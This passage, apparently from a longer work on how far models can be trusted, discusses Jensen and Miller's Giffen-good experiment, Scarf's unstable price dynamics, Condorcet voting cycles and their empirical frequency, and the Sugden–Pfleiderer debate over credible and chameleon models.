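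Jensen and Miller (2008), in *Giffen Behavior and Subsistence Consumption*, thought that economists had been looking at the wrong data. Even if some poor households buy more of a good when its price rises, others buy less, and the market total will usually fall. High demand can also raise the price, so a correlation between the two doesn't show that the higher price made people buy more.

They therefore changed the price themselves. They chose 1,300 poor urban households in the Chinese provinces of Hunan, where the staple food is rice, and Gansu, where it is wheat. Most lived on less than a dollar per person per day. The researchers randomly gave each household either nothing or vouchers for 0.10, 0.20 or 0.30 yuan off each 500 grams of the staple, which normally cost a little over 1 yuan. The vouchers lasted for five months in 2006 and covered about twice what people normally ate. Each household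 member listed everything they had eaten in the previous 24 hours, once before, once during and once after the subsidy.

Jensen and Miller separated the poor from the very poor by the share of calories each household got from its staple before the experiment. They calculated that rice would supply roughly 80% of the calories in the cheapest adequate diet in Hunan, so households above that level probably had too little other food to give up. They expected to see the effect only in households below that level.

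| Households | Change in consumption when the price rises by 1% | Statistical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hunan, all | +0.22% | Not significant |
| Hunan, up to 80% of calories from rice | +0.45% | Significant at the 1% level |
| Hunan, more than 80% from rice | −0.61% | Significant at the 5% level |
| Gansu, all | −0.35% | Not significant |
| Gansu, 40–60% of calories from wheat | +1.07% | Significant only at the 10% level |

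For the second group, a subsidy of 0.20 yuan reduced rice consumption by roughly 8%. Cheaper rice also led households that ate at least 50 grams of meat per person a day to eat more meat, as Marshall's explanation implies. Audits found no sign that households secretly sold their vouchers, which would have given them more cash and might have led them to eat less rice.

The Hunan result is strong because the theory correctly predicted where the effect would appear and where it would reverse. The evidence from Gansu is much weaker. Jensen and Miller found the 40–60% range after looking at how the estimates varied, and they acknowledge that searching through many ranges can produce false positives. They give two plausible reasons for the failure. Only a quarter of households there reported eating any meat, so most had none to give up. The vouchers also covered flour but not shop-bought noodles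 or bread, so people could switch between them. Smaller groups without these problems did seem to show the effect, but Jensen and Miller identified those groups after the experiment too.

They suggest that such behaviour may be common among the 90 million people then classed as urban poor in China, and among poor people elsewhere. They are extrapolating from six counties in Hunan, though the conditions are fairly ordinary. Stigler's inference from the lack of examples was wrong, because the earlier searches had used data that were very unlikely to reveal the effect.

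### Prices that never settle

An economy is in general equilibrium when supply equals demand for every good at once. In 1954 Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved that, under fairly broad conditions, some set of prices achieves this. Many economists hoped that markets would reach those prices by a simple process in which the price of a good rises when demand exceeds supply and falls when supply exceeds demand.

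In 1960 Herbert Scarf constructed an economy in which this fails. A simple version has three people and three goods. Each person owns one unit of one good and wants that good and one other in equal amounts. Ann owns good 1 and wants goods 1 and 2, Ben owns good 2 and wants goods 2 and 3, and Cara owns good 3 and wants goods 3 and 1. In equilibrium all three prices are equal, and everyone keeps half of what they own and trades the other half.

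Suppose each price changes at a rate equal to demand minus supply for that good. Two quantities then never change:

p₁² + p₂² + p₃² and p₁ × p₂ × p₃

The sum of the squared prices stays fixed because everyone spends exactly what their goods are worth, which is true in any such economy. The product of the prices stays fixed because of what Ann, Ben and Cara happen to want. If prices start at 1.4, 1 and 0.2, their squares add up to 3 and their product is 0.28. The only equal prices whose squares add up to 3 are 1, 1 and 1, which have a product of 1. Since the product must stay at 0.28, prices never reach the equilibrium and circle round it for ever.

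One could dismiss this example because few people want goods in fixed pairs. Changing who owns what also alters the result. If each person instead owns the good they don't want, prices that start near the equilibrium return to it.

Between 1972 and 1974 Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Debreu proved something much more general. They considered rules that give demand minus supply for each good at each set of prices. If such a rule is continuous, depends only on relative prices and is consistent with people spending what they have, then some economy of perfectly rational people produces exactly that rule, as long as no price is too close to zero. Prices could therefore circle or move chaotically even when everyone is rational. This ruled out any proof of stability that assumed only individual rationality, so it is a barrier result in the sense used earlier.

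It is also an existence result, because one can choose whatever tastes and possessions produce the rule. In 1986, Alan Kirman and Karl-Josef Koch showed that nearly any rule is still possible even when everyone has identical tastes and owns goods in the same proportions, so that people differ only in how much they own. Werner Hildenbrand instead studied real households, using British and French spending surveys in a 1994 book to argue that household spending becomes more varied as income rises. Under some further assumptions, this makes total demand well behaved. His work suggests that the strangest rules are not typical, though it doesn't establish that real economies are stable.

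Anderson and colleagues (2004), in *Global instability in experimental general equilibrium*, tested Scarf's economy with people in a laboratory. Participants traded in a double auction, where anyone can offer to buy or sell at any time. Scarf's model allows no trading until prices settle, so its equations might not have applied. But average prices converged when the model predicted they would, and when it predicted circling, prices circled in the predicted direction.

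A laboratory experiment like this can't show that real economies are unstable, because the experimenters create the unusual preferences by deciding what to pay participants for. The experiment is like the springs in this respect. But the experimenters don't tell participants how to set prices, so the experiment does test whether Scarf's rule describes how people trade. In effect, it changes an assumption, replacing an imaginary price-setter with human traders, and the result still holds.

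The instability depends on how the market works as well as on what people want. Goeree and Lindsay (2016), in *Market design and the stability of general equilibrium*, repeated the experiment and again found that prices failed to settle and that the traders lost out as a group. When they had people trade under different rules, in what they call a schedule market, prices quickly converged. Jensen and Miller's experiment could show more about the world because the households' tastes and poverty were real, and the researchers changed only the price.

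### Majorities that go round in circles

Suppose three voters are choosing between candidates A, B and C. The first ranks them A, B, C; the second B, C, A; and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each candidate loses a majority vote to another, so "what the majority wants" has no clear meaning. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785.

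To estimate how often it happens, theorists usually assume that each voter is equally likely to have any of the six possible rankings, independently of the others. With three voters, 12 of the 216 combinations produce a cycle, or about 5.6%. With a very large number of voters, the chance that A beats both B and C is

1/4 + arcsin(1/3)/(2π) ≈ 0.304

The chance that A beats both B and C would be 1/4 if the two contests were independent, but it is higher, at about 30.4%, because a voter who ranks A above B is more likely to rank A above C too. Any of the three candidates could be the overall winner, so the chance that there is one is three times this, or about 91.2%, and the chance of a cycle is about 8.8%. The chance of having no overall winner rises to about 25% with five candidates and 49% with ten.

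A 2014 survey by Adrian Van Deemen covered 265 elections from published studies and found cycles in 25 of them, or 9.4%. This rate is an uncertain guide to how often cycles occur, because the elections varied in size and in the number of candidates, and scholars are more likely to write about an election if it has a cycle.

Cycles are much rarer in more systematic collections. Florenz Plassmann and Nicolaus Tideman extracted 883 three-candidate contests from ranked ballots collected by Britain's Electoral Reform Society. They found cycles in 0.7% of these, and in 0.4% of the contests they reconstructed from American surveys in which people rated politicians. A database of 189 ranked-choice elections in the United States between 2004 and 2022 contains one cycle, in a Minneapolis city council race.

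The equal-likelihood assumption is a very specific claim, though it may look like a neutral way to express ignorance about what voters want. It implies that the public is evenly divided between every pair of candidates, so chance alone decides each contest. With a million voters, the typical margin is then only about 1,000 votes. Suppose instead that 50.5% of people prefer A to B, and 50.5% prefer A to C. A's expected lead in each contest is 10,000 votes, ten times the typical random variation, so A almost certainly wins both and a cycle is practically impossible.

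A different slight imbalance makes a cycle practically certain. If the three rankings in the first example have a probability of 17% each and the other three about 16.3% each, every candidate has an expected lead of about 6,700 votes over the next one in the circle. So the figure of 8.8% holds only at an exact balance, and in a large electorate almost any departure from it pushes the probability towards 0 or 1. In 2003 Ilia Tsetlin, Michel Regenwetter and Bernard Grofman proved that, with three candidates, every departure lowers the chance of a cycle in the limit of a large electorate unless the population's underlying preferences are cyclic.

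Real preferences usually depart from balance in a way that prevents cycles. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that no cycle is possible with an odd number of voters if voters and candidates can be placed on a line from left to right, and each voter prefers the closer of any two candidates on the same side of them. The middle voter's favourite then beats every other candidate. Real politics is messier, but it is much closer to this model than to one where a million people rank candidates at random, with every ranking equally likely. The theorems about random reward functions rely on a similar equal-likelihood assumption.

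The rarity of voting cycles is less reassuring when someone can choose what people vote on. William Riker argued that politicians deliberately create cycles by introducing a new issue or amendment that splits the majority. In 2003 Gerry Mackie re-examined Riker's historical examples and concluded that nearly all were mistaken. Such manipulation is possible in principle, but there seem to be few clear cases even where people have a motive for it.

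### Credible worlds and chameleons

In *Credible Worlds*, the economist Sugden (2000) defends learning from invented models that have not yet been put to a test like Jensen and Miller's. He uses two models he particularly admires as examples.

The first is George Akerlof's 1970 model of the market for used cars. Owners know how good their cars are, but buyers know only the average quality of the cars on sale. Suppose a car's value to its owner is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $10,000, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. At a price of $4,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. The average car on sale is then worth $2,000 to its owner and $3,000 to a buyer, so nobody will pay $4,000. The same argument works at every price, so no one sells a car, although every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

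The second is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. It starts with two kinds of coin scattered on a board of 64 squares, with some squares left empty. Whenever fewer than a third of a coin's neighbours are of its own kind, it moves to the nearest empty square where at least a third are. Sharply separated neighbourhoods usually form, even though the rule would allow every coin to stay in a mixed one.

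Sugden notes that neither author explains exactly how to draw conclusions about the world from the model. A proof establishes only what happens in the model, so any conclusion about the world has to rest on induction. Someone who sees segregated housing in Baltimore, Philadelphia and Detroit will expect to find it in Cleveland, and Sugden asks why one can't also reason from imaginary cities to real ones. Deriving a result again under other assumptions helps, but it only supports an inference from one model to another. He argues that the inference from model to world is reasonable if the model is credible, meaning that its world could be real given what we know about how things work. Its assumptions must fit together naturally and fit what we know about causes. He compares a credible model to a realistic novel, whose characters never existed but behave as people like them would.

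He admits that he can't fully say what makes a model credible. The cases above suggest that his criterion is useful but not sufficient. Voters who choose rankings at random are not credible, and the figure based on them was misleading. But the false story about Irish potatoes was credible enough to appear in textbooks.

A model's credibility also doesn't establish which of several possible causes produced an outcome. Schelling's model refutes the claim that sharp segregation requires strong prejudice, but it doesn't show that mild preferences segregated Philadelphia, since discrimination by lenders and landlords could also have done so. Akerlof's mechanism may not explain the used-car market either. Sugden notes that Akerlof gave no evidence that owners of nearly new cars know much more than buyers, and that guarantees might solve the problem. In 1982 Eric Bond found that pickup trucks that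 had changed hands needed no more repairs than similar ones that hadn't. Sugden would presumably accept this as a reason to doubt one application of the model, while still expecting the mechanism to matter in other markets, such as insurance.

Pfleiderer (2020), in *Chameleons*, is more worried about how people use models after publication. A chameleon is a model whose assumptions have little connection to the real world but whose conclusions people apply to it anyway. Pfleiderer accepts such models as thought experiments, which he calls bookshelf models, but he objects when people shorten "Q shows that X follows from these assumptions" to "Q shows that X". Foss (2014), in *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers*, quotes Pfleiderer's description of how defenders then answer criticism. They answer doubts about the assumptions by saying that all models are unrealistic, and doubts about the conclusion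 by saying that nobody has yet refuted it with data, so X is "innocent until proven guilty".

*Why High Leverage is Optimal for Banks* (DeAngelo and Stulz, 2013) describes a model in which banks should fund themselves almost entirely with borrowed money, because people value safe deposits that they can withdraw at any time. The model leaves out deposit insurance, taxes and conflicts of interest between managers and investors. It legitimately shows that high borrowing doesn't by itself prove that something has gone wrong. But the paper also draws a policy conclusion, that limits on borrowing make it harder for regulated banks to compete with unregulated ones. *Bank Leverage, Welfare, and Regulation* replies that the case for high borrowing depends critically on special and unrealistic assumptions. If a bank has borrowed $95 of every $100 it lends, a 6% loss makes it insolvent, and taxpayers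 may have to pay.

Pfleiderer would filter models through what we already know about the world before using them for policy. Hatcher and Minford (2023), in *Chameleon models in economics*, object to rejecting models in advance and recommend testing them rigorously against data wherever possible. Giffen's case supports them to some extent, since many economists would have filtered out upward-sloping demand as a fiction, but a good experiment found it.

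Sugden and Pfleiderer disagree less than their tones suggest. Both think a model's assumptions have to fit what we know about causes, and neither thinks a valid proof is enough. Sugden explains how a good model can give someone a reason to believe something, and Pfleiderer objects to people who claim that reason without checking the assumptions. Which of them is more useful depends partly on whether the model can be tested. Researchers could hand out rice vouchers at random, and it would have done little harm if the theory had been wrong. Nobody can assign banking rules to countries at random to see which banks fail, so regulators have to rely much more on judging the assumptions.
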